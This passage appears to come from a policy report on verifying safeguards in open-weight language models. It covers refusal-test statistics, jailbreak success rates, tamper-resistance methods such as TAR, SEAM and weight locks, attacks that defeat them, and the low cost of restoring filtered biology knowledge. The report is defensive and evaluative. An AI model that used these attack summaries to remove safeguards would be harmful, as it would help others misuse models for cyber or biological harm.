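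To show with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 percent, a tester needs enough requests, *n*, that 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05. This gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99, or about 298.1, so the model must refuse all of 299 requests. If it answers one, the tester needs 473 requests in total to reach the same conclusion.

| Result | What it supports at 95 percent confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 of 30 requests answered | Compliance rate below 9.5% |
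| 0 of 59 answered | Below 5% |
| 0 of 299 answered | Below 1% |
| 0 of 2,995 answered | Below 0.1% |
| 5 of 30 answered | Above 6.8% |
| 10 of 10 answered | Above 74% |
| 50 of 50 answered | Above 94% |

A small test is much better at exposing a bad safeguard than at confirming a good one. If a pledge allows a model to comply with at most 5 percent of misuse requests, five compliant answers out of 30 are enough to show a breach, but 30 refusals are not enough to show that the pledge has been kept. GLM-5.2's record on just ten exploit tasks implies that it would accept at least 74 percent of similar tasks, though "similar" is narrow here because all ten involve flaws in the same piece of software.

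In an early test of the same kind, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania sent DeepSeek's R1 model 50 harmful prompts, and it blocked none of them. Dyos (2025) covered the result in *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts*. If the prompts were representative, R1 would have answered at least 94 percent of similar prompts.

These calculations assume that the trials are independent. If a tester sends the same 30 requests ten times each, the 300 answers contain less information than answers to 300 different requests would, because a model tends to treat the same request in the same way. If the correlation between answers to the same request is 0.5, the 300 answers contain about as much information as 300 / (1 + 9 × 0.5), or 55, independent ones. With no failures, the upper limit would then be about 5 percent instead of 1 percent. Repeating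 requests is still useful because an attacker can also ask more than once.

Making the requests representative is harder, because nobody has a list of what future criminals will ask. All 30 cyber requests state a malicious purpose, so the refusal rate applies mainly to people who admit their intent. Adding 269 more requests of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't fix this bias.

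### DeepSeek in 2025 and 2026

CAISI first published safeguard results for Chinese models in September 2025. It tested DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 and compared them with three closed American models and the open gpt-oss. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, responded to 94 percent of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for the American reference models.

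TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that the testers ran the downloaded weights instead of using DeepSeek's online service. It gives success rates for public jailbreaks of 95 to 100 percent on DeepSeek and 5 to 12 percent on the American models. Even a fair number of grading mistakes would not close a gap this wide.

The next DeepSeek assessment, in May 2026, covered only capability and cost, not safeguards. CAISI described V4 Pro as the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated. The GLM-5.2 comparison in July included DeepSeek V4, which answered more of the sensitive biological questions than GLM-5.2 did.

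In its May assessment, CAISI committed in advance to a set of capability benchmarks, so it could not choose the ones that made DeepSeek look weakest. A verifier testing safeguards could likewise commit in advance to a set of harmful requests and jailbreaks.

Comparing R1-0528's 94 percent with GLM-5.2's low compliance on the cyber set does not establish that Chinese safeguards improved in less than a year, though they may have. The models come from different companies, and the testers changed how they used jailbreaks. To measure the change, CAISI would have to run the same test on both models. It can still do this if it has kept its copy of R1-0528, because the weights do not change. Closed models are harder to compare over time because a developer can withdraw an old version, leaving outsiders with only the scores they recorded.

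### When other testers repeat the check

Other governments can test the same models. On 30 October 2026 Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own evaluation of GLM-5.3, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). It found the model more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code. The evaluation concerned the model's abilities, but a government that can run GLM-5.3 to measure those can also test how it responds to harmful requests.

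Companies can test their competitors' released weights in the same way. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic, reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. The same attacks failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this comparison, but anyone with the weights can check the GLM-5.3 half.

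These figures look much worse than the American government's finding that GLM-5.2 was moderately robust to public jailbreaks. The two tests used different models and different attacks, so their results don't contradict each other. They suggest that a test using only one collection of jailbreaks could be badly misleading, and that a verifier should welcome results from testers who use other methods.

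Governments have no common procedure for resolving such differences, so two honest governments could test the same file and disagree about whether it passed. The network's guide does not cover safeguard testing. In January 2026, CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* acknowledged that consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations "are only beginning to emerge".

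### What a pass is worth

A model that refuses direct requests may have almost no resistance to a determined user. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026), a November study from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that the model complied with 0.3 percent of direct harmful requests and up to 99.4 percent under attack. A government that tested only direct requests could have certified it as one of the safest models available.

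A test that includes jailbreaks is more demanding, but it still covers only people who don't modify the weights. CAISI kept the model-level safeguards active in all its tests, so it calls its results a lower bound.

A pass therefore supports only the claim that these files resisted these requests and jailbreaks at a rate the sample was large enough to establish. This has some value because many people who might misuse a model have neither the skill nor the patience to alter it. A pass also gives the developer credit for work that its competitors may have skipped.

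A failure is more informative than a pass. If the original files help with a task they are supposed to refuse under the pledge, an attacker needs no budget, and the developer cannot blame a copy that someone else altered. It therefore makes sense to test the unaltered weights first, since a failure also breaks any stronger promise about the same tasks. A model that passes still has to be tested by people who are allowed to fine-tune it.

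## Testing whether the safeguards survive modification

To test tamper resistance, a verifier changes the weights of its own copy of a model, usually by fine-tuning it, and then measures how readily the copy helps with harmful requests. Developers of open models seem to rarely do this. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no sign in public disclosures that they comprehensively test their models with the safeguards removed, so a rival government would probably have to produce most of the evidence itself.

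A rival government would learn the most from testing models whose safeguards go beyond ordinary refusal training. Researchers have proposed several ways to make safeguards survive modification, although *Beyond the Binary* describes such methods as "early-stage and technically demanding".

### Training against simulated attacks

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced a method called TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance. The developer attacks its own model again and again during training, and adjusts the weights each time so that the attack achieves less:

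1. Start with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard.
2. Fine-tune a temporary copy on harmful material for 64 steps, as an attacker would. A step is one small adjustment of the weights.
3. Measure how harmful the copy has become.
4. Adjust the original weights to reduce that harm, while keeping the model's ordinary abilities close to what they were.
5. Discard the copy and repeat with another simulated attack.

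In symbols, TAR looks for the weights θ that minimize

λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

Here attack(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attack, and E is the average over many such attacks. L_TR measures how far the attacked model falls short of the developer's safety goal. L_retain measures the loss of ordinary ability, and the two λ values set how much each measure counts.

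L_retain has two parts. The first is the model's error in predicting ordinary text. The second is the squared distance between the model's internal activity on that text and the activity of the model from step 1. This second part discourages training changes unrelated to the safeguard.

An exact version of step 4 would have to trace the effect of every weight through all 64 steps of the attack. TAR reduces the computation with an approximation that treats the attack as a fixed shift in the weights.

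The choice of L_TR mattered a great deal. When the team trained the model to maximize the attacker's error, it learned to disrupt the first few steps of an attack, but the attacker quickly recovered. Training the attacked copy to be as uncertain as possible about the next word worked much better, and eventually obstructed the simulated attacker at every step.

The team tested TAR on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, using multiple-choice questions about biosecurity that stand in for more dangerous knowledge. The unprotected model answered 70.5 percent correctly, while guessing would give 25 percent. The TAR model scored 28.1 percent before any attack and averaged 35.2 percent across 26 different fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. Attacks brought models with other defences back above 60 percent.

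This protection also removed a good deal of the model's ordinary knowledge, with scores in unrelated fields falling by an average of 10.6 percentage points across the three subjects the team tested. TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals than at preserving restrictions on knowledge. After fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks still worked more than 60 percent of the time, compared with 72.5 percent for the ordinary model. Tamirisa and colleagues reported that some kinds of fine-tuning unlike those used in training defeated the protection, and they urged others to test the method against a wide range of attacks.

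### Making harmful training ruin the model

*Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) presents a different approach, called SEAM. An attacker can still train the model on harmful material, but SEAM is designed to make that training destroy the model's other abilities.

The method relies on gradients. A gradient is the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise the model's error fastest, so training moves the weights the opposite way. Let g_a be the gradient on harmful examples and g_b the gradient on ordinary ones. SEAM adds a penalty equal to the cosine of the angle between them:

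L_sd(θ) = cos(g_a, g_b)

The penalty is lowest, at −1, when the two gradients point in opposite directions. If an attacker then takes a training step of size η on harmful examples, the model's error on ordinary tasks changes by approximately

−η · ‖g_a‖ · ‖g_b‖ · cos(g_a, g_b)

where ‖g_a‖ and ‖g_b‖ are the lengths of the gradients. When the cosine is negative, this expression is positive, so each step towards harm makes the model worse at everything else. The approximation is good only for small steps near the released weights. Whether the trap still works after hundreds of steps is a matter for experiment.

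The full loss function has two more terms:

L(θ) = L_ul(θ) + α · L_up(θ) + β · L_sd(θ)

L_ul rewards the model for large errors on harmful answers. This forces the attacker to train for longer, which gives the trap more time to do damage. L_up trains the model to refuse and keeps it stable, and α and β set the balance between the terms.

On a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, SEAM barely affected normal use. After the strongest attack, the model's average score on general tests fell from about 51 percent to below 30 percent, close to guessing on some of them. Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised only if it scores above 10 percent for harmfulness and still scores above 30 percent on the general tests. No attack in their main series produced a model that met both conditions.

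Another of their results is less reassuring. They trained SEAM on seven categories of harm and attacked it with examples from the remaining seven. After the weakest attack, the model scored 11.7 percent for harmfulness and 49.7 percent on the general tests. By the paper's own rule, the model was compromised, although the unprotected model scored 27.1 percent for harmfulness. A verifier should therefore test kinds of harm that the developer may not have prepared for.

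### Locks that make training harder

Two proposals from 2026 are meant to obstruct all further training, whatever its purpose. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes one of them, SpecDef, which rescales parts of the weights so that the model gives the same answers as before but becomes extremely sensitive to changes in them. Training steps of normal size then overshoot and wreck the model, and steps small enough to be safe make almost no progress.

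Applying SpecDef to a 20-billion-parameter model took less than 15 seconds. In tests on a smaller model, it changed benchmark scores by about a point at most. When the rescaling was strong enough, ordinary fine-tuning failed at every setting the team tried.

Rosati and colleagues then proved that an informed attacker can undo such locks. Suppose the defender multiplies certain values in the weights by α. The attacker can reduce the effective multiplier to α^(1/*k*) by making the model about *k* times larger. If α is a million, tripling the model's size reduces the multiplier to 100. The size needed to reach a given multiplier grows only with the logarithm of α, so the defender gains little by choosing a larger α.

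In an experiment on a small model, the attackers had to make the locked model about four times larger when α was 100,000 and ten times larger when α was 10 million. The proof covers a broad class of defences that work by slowing training. Rosati and colleagues conclude that such defences can prevent people from removing safeguards by accident and can deter attackers with little skill or money, but would not stop a determined state.

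Training a model takes more memory than running it, because training has to keep the intermediate results of every layer. Researchers at Apple used this difference to build another kind of lock, DLR-Lock, described in *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues, 2026). It replaces a large component in each layer of a model with a long chain of thin ones that gives nearly the same output. The modified model needs far more computing resources to train but is only somewhat slower to run.

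They also give a definition of locking that could be useful in an agreement. Let *f* be the original model and *g* the locked one. For any task *T* and level of performance *p*, the lock must satisfy

C_T(*g* → *p*) ≥ κ · C_T(*f* → *p*)

C is the fewest hours of processor time in which any attack can bring the model to that level. The locking factor κ is the number of times by which the lock multiplies C. The locked model must also perform almost as well as the original before anyone attacks it. The definition assumes that attackers know exactly how the lock works. It also assumes that they have far less computing power than they would need to train a similar model, either from scratch or on the locked model's outputs, because no lock can stop someone who has enough to do either.

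The team fine-tuned locked and unlocked versions of a 0.6-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia text. The unlocked version matched the locked version's best result with at least 6.4 times less computation, then surpassed it. The lock also lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test from 40.3 to 36.8 percent.

A factor of 6.4 is a modest obstacle when the original attack is cheap. If it applied to Llama 2-Chat, Lermen and colleagues' attack would cost less than $1,300 instead of less than $200. An attacker could also convert the locked model back to an ordinary design, which Sakamoto and colleagues estimate would cost about as much as locking it did. One person could do this and share the unlocked copy with everyone else.

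DLR-Lock makes every kind of fine-tuning more expensive, for honest users as well as attackers, so a developer would have a commercial reason to keep κ low.

### How changes in the test overturned earlier results

These defences have often looked much better in their developers' first results than in later results. In December 2024, four months after the TAR paper, Qi and colleagues published *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, which became the standard warning about this problem. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) cite it as evidence that such safeguards fail under simple variations of the fine-tuning attacks they are meant to resist. Wang and colleagues cite it as showing that most defences fail when an attacker trains more intensively or uses more harmful examples.

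Rosati and colleagues later showed that a single training setting can determine whether a safeguard appears to survive fine-tuning. They fine-tuned models on biosecurity material and counted the steps each one took to exceed 60 percent on a test of that subject. At the gentlest of five settings, the TAR model was still at 31 percent after 510 steps. At the other four, it passed 60 percent after an average of 66 to 126 steps.

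At those four settings, TAR still took three to seven times as many steps as an unprotected Llama model. But the unprotected model started with a higher score, so this comparison somewhat overstates TAR's effect. In the same experiment, a model from *Deep Ignorance* (2025), trained on data filtered to remove dangerous material, resisted modification for longer than models with any of the defences added after training.

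The results also depend on luck. For one of the other defences, the average over three runs was 223 steps, with a standard deviation of 248. Two governments could therefore run the same attack on the same file and get very different results, so each should repeat the attack several times and report the full range.

### TamperBench

Hossain and colleagues developed TamperBench, an open-source toolkit, to standardize these tests. Testers who use it must choose which attacks to try, how hard to try them, how to measure harm, and how to check that the attacked model is still useful.

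Five of its nine attacks fine-tune the model on harmful or harmless data, including harmful data in other languages. Three combine fine-tuning with jailbreak prompts, an approach known as jailbreak-tuning. The last leaves the weights unchanged and disturbs the model's internal activity while it runs.

For each combination of model and attack, an automated search tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result. With nine attacks, that makes 360 runs per model. The search is the main protection against the mistake of testing a defence at only one setting.

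In a close case, the result can depend on which harm test is used. The 0-to-1 score the team used had correlations of only 0.54 to 0.71 with scores on three other harm tests in the toolkit.

The limit on lost competence can matter just as much. Without it, the search for the most harmful version of one Qwen model lowered its score on a broad knowledge test from 59 to 18 percent. The limit is especially important for methods like SEAM, which is meant to leave the attacker with a useless model. A tester who measured only compliance with harmful requests might report that SEAM had failed when it had worked as intended.

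A form of jailbreak-tuning was the most effective attack on 14 of the 21 models in the main test, but plain fine-tuning on harmful data was almost as effective. Larger models were no more resistant in a preliminary test, in which a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model reached a harm score of 0.86 and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model reached 0.93.

TAR did best among the specially defended models, lowering the worst result by 0.12 compared with the same Llama model without it. But before any attack, the TAR model scored only about 18 percent on the knowledge test, compared with about 45 percent for the unprotected model. Some of the difference came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers. A treaty that rewarded only resistance would encourage developers to release damaged models, or at least to claim that they could.

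The team also built its own versions of seven defences, including TAR, and applied each to three models. None withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful.

Someone could truthfully describe a model protected by a defence called Booster as highly resistant or barely resistant, depending on the strength of the attack they had in mind. The team tuned Booster against a weak attack that allowed at most 64 training steps and used mostly harmless data. After that attack, one protected Qwen model scored only 0.07 for harmfulness. Under a full-strength attack, every version of Booster and TAR in this experiment scored at least 0.82.

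### Attacks that need no training

Kuo and colleagues asked whether an attacker needs to fine-tune a protected model. TAR and SEAM are designed to stop harmful fine-tuning, but much of the harmful knowledge is already in the model, so an attacker may only need to get past its refusals.

The team trained its own TAR and SEAM versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and attacked them with well-known techniques that involve no fine-tuning. On BeaverTails, a collection of harmful questions, the share of harmful answers rose from 2 to 73 percent for SEAM, from 5 to 26 percent for TAR, and from 13 to 85 percent for the ordinary model.

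These figures count a question as answered if any of 96 versions of the attack worked, so they reflect what a persistent attacker could achieve. When the team used separate questions to choose one version in advance, SEAM gave harmful answers 58 percent of the time and TAR 6 percent. The attacks did little damage to either model's general knowledge.

TAR's relatively good result may not be reliable. Another experiment in the same paper, also on BeaverTails and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, gives much higher rates of 83 percent for TAR and 98 percent for SEAM. TAR also made the model less capable, as it did in TamperBench. In the first experiment, the TAR model scored 47 percent on a general knowledge test, compared with 68 percent for the ordinary model.

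Kuo and colleagues propose a repair called ART, which simulates this kind of attack during training, much as TAR simulates fine-tuning. On a small Gemma model, adding ART reduced the attack's success rate from 80 to 64 percent for SEAM and from 76 to 55 percent for TAR. On the unprotected model, the success rate fell from 93 to 49 percent, but the model also began refusing 11 percent of harmless requests. ART helps, but it won't stop someone who can repeat a request, because the attack still succeeds about half the time or more.

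The tests of TAR in the table use different versions of the model and different measures of harm, so their results are not directly comparable.

| Test | What the attacker could do | Result for TAR |
|---|---|---|
| Tamirisa and colleagues | 26 fine-tuning attacks | 35% on biosecurity questions, against 70.5% without TAR |
| Rosati and colleagues | Fine-tuning at the gentlest setting | 31% on biosecurity questions after 510 steps |
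| Rosati and colleagues | Fine-tuning at four other settings | Above 60% after 66 to 126 steps |
| Hossain and colleagues | Nine attacks with 40 settings each | Worst harm score about 0.76, against 0.88 without TAR |
| Kuo and colleagues | Up to 96 attempts, no fine-tuning | 26% harmful answers, against 85% without TAR |

The new locks may have the same weakness. DLR-Lock makes a model harder to train, but running it still takes little compute, so an attack that involves no training would avoid most of the added difficulty. A verifier should try these attacks first because they take little compute, and if one succeeds, the more demanding tests are unnecessary.

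### Choosing the attack budget

The budget should reflect the people the safeguard is meant to stop. A few dollars is enough to represent curious users and companies that weaken a safeguard by accident. A criminal group might have several skilled members and thousands of dollars. Tamirisa and colleagues exclude anyone who could spend a significant fraction of the cost of pre-training, because such an attacker could build a model without safeguards.

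Many papers state the attacker's budget as a number of training steps, which would be a poor unit for a treaty. One step can process four examples or four thousand, and the computation it requires depends on the size of the model. Processor hours are better because they measure what the attacker has to pay for. The total should include failed attempts, as in Sakamoto and colleagues' definition, because an attacker who doesn't know the right settings has to search for them.

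However, an attack becomes much cheaper once someone publishes it. Suppose each of the 360 runs in a test like TamperBench costs $20. The whole search costs $7,200, but anyone who copies the best attack pays only $20. A model could therefore withstand attackers with a $5,000 budget until the attack is published, then fail against the same budget even though its weights haven't changed. Attackers also need less skill once someone turns a difficult attack into a simple program.

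For this reason, a verifier should report both how much effort it took to find an attack and how much it would take to repeat it. The second figure is more relevant to public safety, because most people who misuse a model will follow somebody else's instructions. The first is a better indication of how careful the developer was. A developer could reasonably have missed an attack that took a rival six months and a large team to find, but missing one that took an afternoon is much harder to excuse.

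A test should also specify how many attempts the attacker gets. In Kuo and colleagues' test of TAR, a single attack version chosen in advance produced harmful answers to 6 percent of questions, but 96 versions together produced them for 26 percent. Once an attacker has downloaded the weights, nobody can count the attempts or cut off access. A realistic test should therefore allow as many attempts as the attacker's budget will buy.

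### What a treaty could claim

For modified weights, the checkable form of a claim needs two additions, a limit on lost usefulness and a date:

> A tester who spends no more than $10,000 and uses attack classes that were public on the day of release cannot raise model M's compliance rate on test D above 5 percent without lowering its general ability by more than a tenth.

A model with useful knowledge of the subject would probably fail the test even with the best defences described above. A test with a budget low enough for it to pass would cover little more than accidents, though that might still be useful. One of the defended models that Hossain and colleagues tested scored 0.26 for harmfulness after harmless fine-tuning, compared with 0.35 for the unprotected version, but it did no better against deliberate attacks.

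A claim about relative cost would be easier to satisfy. Following the definition of κ, a state could promise that removing the safeguards from its model costs at least five times as much as removing them from a named older model. A rival could disprove this by finding a cheaper attack. The claim might hold for a while if the developer used a lock, but five times a few hundred dollars is still affordable for almost anyone who wants to commit a serious crime.

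Neither claim is likely to stay true for long if it covers future attacks. The warning from Qi and colleagues came four months after TAR, and Kuo and colleagues' results came about a year after SEAM. Rosati and colleagues published a safeguard and a way to defeat it in the same paper. Three cases are too few for a forecast, but researchers challenged all three safeguards within about a year, and people will use copies of an open model for years.

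If a treaty required safeguards to withstand all attacks, including future ones, a newly discovered attack could suddenly put a developer in breach even if it had done everything right. A rival that discovered an attack might also keep it secret until an accusation was politically useful. Few governments would sign such a treaty if they understood this requirement, and those that signed might not take it seriously.

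The date in the claim deals with most of this problem, because a new class of attack would show that the model had become less safe without putting the developer in breach. The treaty could then require the developer to test its next model against that class of attack, and the rival could check the result by running the same kind of attack on that model.

SEAM shows that a developer's compliance can depend on which attacks a treaty covers. Kuo and colleagues used attacks that were already well known, but SEAM was designed to resist only harmful fine-tuning. If a treaty had covered every public class of attack, a developer who released a SEAM model in good faith would have been in breach immediately. Under a treaty that covered only fine-tuning, the developer could have complied even though the model answered 73 percent of the harmful questions. The broader wording is better for public safety,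 and it is fair if the developer knows the list of attack classes before release and can run the same tests.

Even then, a pass would be weak evidence about the model a year later. A government that wants to know how dangerous a release could become should assume that someone will eventually remove the refusals, and should measure what the model can do without them.

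## Measuring what the model can do once its safeguards are gone

Worst-case capability is what a model can do after a skilled person has removed its refusals and trained it for harmful tasks. The tester starts by removing the refusals, which avoids most of the argument over how long they should have lasted. A developer can do well on such a test by releasing a model that never learned the dangerous material, or one that adds little to what people can already get elsewhere.

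### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Data filtering rests on the idea that a model can't reveal what it never learned. In *Deep Ignorance*, published in August 2025, researchers from UK AISI and the non-profit EleutherAI tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They trained one on ordinary text and the others on text filtered to remove material related to biological threats.

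Each model trained on 500 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) of web text, then on 50 billion tokens with more science in them. The full filter had two stages:

1. A program searched every document for 6,178 technical terms, which a language model had extracted from papers on risky areas of biology. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stayed in. This settled the matter for about 91 percent of documents.
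2. A small language model, trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, read the remaining documents and decided which to remove.

The strict version of the filter skipped the second stage and removed everything the search had flagged, about 8 percent of the web text and 9 percent of the later material. In one trial the search caught 98 percent of the relevant documents, but more than half of the documents it flagged were irrelevant. The strict version also takes little computation, since even the two-stage filter added less than 1 percent to the computation for training.

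The team tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of biological knowledge that is related to weapons but fairly harmless. Always picking the longest answer on this test scores 46 percent, while random guessing would score 25 percent. The team therefore dropped 405 of the 1,273 questions, all of which three other models had answered correctly from the options alone. On the rest, the unfiltered model scored 43 percent and the strictly filtered one 35 percent. In a harder version that doesn't show the model the four options together, they scored 36 and 24 percent. Filtering lowered the average score on general tests by only half a percentage point.

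The filtered models did best when the team tried to teach them the missing material, resisting up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens, more than ten times as much as defences added after training did. One such defence, circuit breaking, trains a finished model to scramble its internal activity when a harmful subject comes up. Before any attack, it did slightly better than filtering on the multiple-choice questions, but fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid it. The same fine-tuning taught the filtered models nothing about biological threats.

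A user can get around filtering by putting the missing knowledge in the prompt. The team wrote 1,000 new questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the relevant abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the two methods work better together. But no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. The team points out that a person who can find the right paper can also read it, which limits how much the model adds. This limit is less reassuring when an AI agent can search for hours and combine many papers that a novice wouldn't understand.

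Filtering may also work better against some dangers than others. Earlier attempts to filter out toxic text gave little protection, and the team suspects that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies. If so, it will probably protect less against cyberattacks, because much of what an attacker needs is ordinary programming skill.

### What it costs to restore the missing knowledge

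Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning sounds like a lot of work, but it takes little computing power. A standard estimate of the number of operations needed to train a language model is

C ≈ 6 · P · D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. With 6.86 billion parameters and 305 million tokens, C is about 1.26 × 10¹⁹.

*Deep Ignorance* reports that its training runs needed a factor of 8.32 instead of 6, mainly because they repeated some calculations to save memory. This raises C to 1.74 × 10¹⁹. The H100 processors in those runs averaged 558 trillion operations per second, so one of them would finish the attack in about 8.7 hours. At $5 an hour, that costs $43.

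This is consistent with the time the team recorded, about 17 hours on two H200 processors (about as fast as H100s) for attacks that included four fine-tuning runs. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) treats the 17 hours as the total for all four runs and estimates that one full run costs about $50. If each run took 17 hours, each would still cost only $170.

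An attacker who had to try 40 settings at $50 each would spend $2,000. Finding suitable training material could cost much more. *Deep Ignorance* notes that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and suggests that an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and help from experts. These requirements could stop an individual or small group, unless somebody else publishes the data or an already altered model.

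It would not stop a state. At $5 per processor-hour, a million dollars buys 200,000 processor-hours, enough to repeat the attack about 23,000 times or to train a dozen unfiltered models of this size from scratch, at about 15,600 processor-hours each.

The leading open models are much larger, but size alone would not make the attack too expensive for a government. The same attack would cost about $320 on a model that uses 50 billion parameters for each token, and about $32,000 if that model also needed 100 times as much text. A developer can reasonably claim that filtering hinders people without money, data or expertise, but these figures don't support a claim that it would stop a government.

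### What later studies found

Later work confirms that filtering outlasts methods applied to a finished model, but the absolute cost of undoing it remains low.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. Removing tokens damaged knowledge of the neighbouring subject, biology, less than removing documents did. With token removal, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation, compared with about one-thirtieth for document removal. Undoing token removal by fine-tuning took 13 times as much text as undoing a leading method that suppresses knowledge after training.

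Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further by training a model to be bad at the subject. They removed medical documents from the training text, then used some of them at regular intervals to make the model's predictions about medicine worse. In a model with about a billion parameters, an attacker needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to undo this, about twenty times the 0.10 million needed after filtering alone. Training on 2.09 million tokens would still take less than a minute at the speed of the *Deep Ignorance* processors. These counts are based on how well the model predicted medical text, and the suppressed model lagged behind the filtered one for longer on medical questions.

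Maiwald and colleagues, several of them from UK AISI, studied models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Biologists use these models to predict how mutations affect a protein, and developers usually publish the weights. The team removed viral proteins from the training data and measured how much fine-tuning on those proteins it took to match an unfiltered model. Recovery cost between $47 and $79 for the largest model, which has 3 billion parameters. The sequences are mostly public, so the need to find them offers little protection here.

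Evidence is mixed on whether filtering lasts longer in larger models. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger protein models needed more fine-tuning to recover the filtered capabilities, even as a share of their original training. In Rathi and Radford's language models, that share fell as the models grew. Results from a model with a few billion parameters may not hold for one with a trillion.

| Study | What the developer removed | Fine-tuning used in the attack | Approximate computing cost |
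|---|---|---|---|
| *Deep Ignorance* | Risky biology, from a 6.9-billion-parameter model | 305 million tokens | $50 |
| Maiwald and colleagues | Viral proteins, from a 3-billion-parameter model | 14 to 24 × 10¹⁸ operations | $47 to $79 |
| Glarou and Jaggi, filtering only | Medicine, from a 1-billion-parameter model | 0.10 million tokens | Under $1 |
| Glarou and Jaggi, with suppression | Medicine, from a 1-billion-parameter model | 2.09 million tokens | Under $1 |

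The most direct challenge to *Deep Ignorance* came in October 2026 from a group that included several of SpecDef's developers. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) starts from the principle behind SpecDef, that two sets of weights can give the same answers and still respond differently to training. Similarly, 2 × 6 and 3 × 4 are equal, but adding one to the first number in each gives 18 and 16.

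The team rewrote the weights of the filtered *Deep Ignorance* model in this way, without changing its answers, and briefly fine-tuned it on biology questions. It scored 69 percent on the questions it trained on, the same as the unfiltered model. The filtered model with its original weights scored 58.5 percent. Rewriting the unfiltered model's weights slowed its learning to below the filtered model's rate.

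Rosati and colleagues conclude that the resistance in *Deep Ignorance* was an artifact of how the weights happened to be written, but their experiment does not fully support this. The attack lasted only 293 steps and they ran it three times. On new questions, the rewritten filtered model scored 54 percent and the unfiltered one 60 percent, a gap that could be due to chance. Their mathematical result is firmer. They construct a tiny model that contains no information about a task but learns it in a single step, so a lack of information does not by itself guarantee slow relearning.

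A developer could make an unfiltered model look filtered by changing its weights so that it relearns slowly. Slow relearning is therefore weak evidence about what the training data contained. Proving which data a developer used is a separate problem.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (December 2025) proposes collecting the dangerous knowledge in one part of the model during training and deleting that part before release. It reports that this became more effective as models grew. The method would also let a developer keep a complete version for trusted users or for its government, and a rival testing the published weights would learn nothing about that version.

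### Training a model to be as dangerous as possible

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI ran a detailed worst-case test, described in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). The researchers removed the refusals from the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, and then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and cyberattacks. They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

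OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) addresses whether an attacker could bring the model up to what OpenAI calls High capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. It also addresses whether the release would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models.

The team used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and is rewarded for the better ones. Refusals fell to nearly zero, with little loss of general ability. For biology, the team also trained the model to search the web and find mistakes in laboratory procedures.

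The biology results show that testing a model only as released can greatly understate what it can do. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After further training, it scored higher than human experts. It still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even though the team had trained it for that task.

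OpenAI mainly compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, a closed model of its own that it had judged to be below High capability. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and trailed it on the other three. On a group of tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1-0528 with web search. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss fell short of High capability and added little to what existing open models could do.

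Training for cyberattacks achieved much less. The team trained the model on 264 practice challenges, but it barely improved on the professional ones it had not seen, and it could not complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so the team had no refusals to remove. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor use of time and tools. If this holds for other models, a test of the unaltered weights may come closer to the worst case for cyberattacks than for biology.

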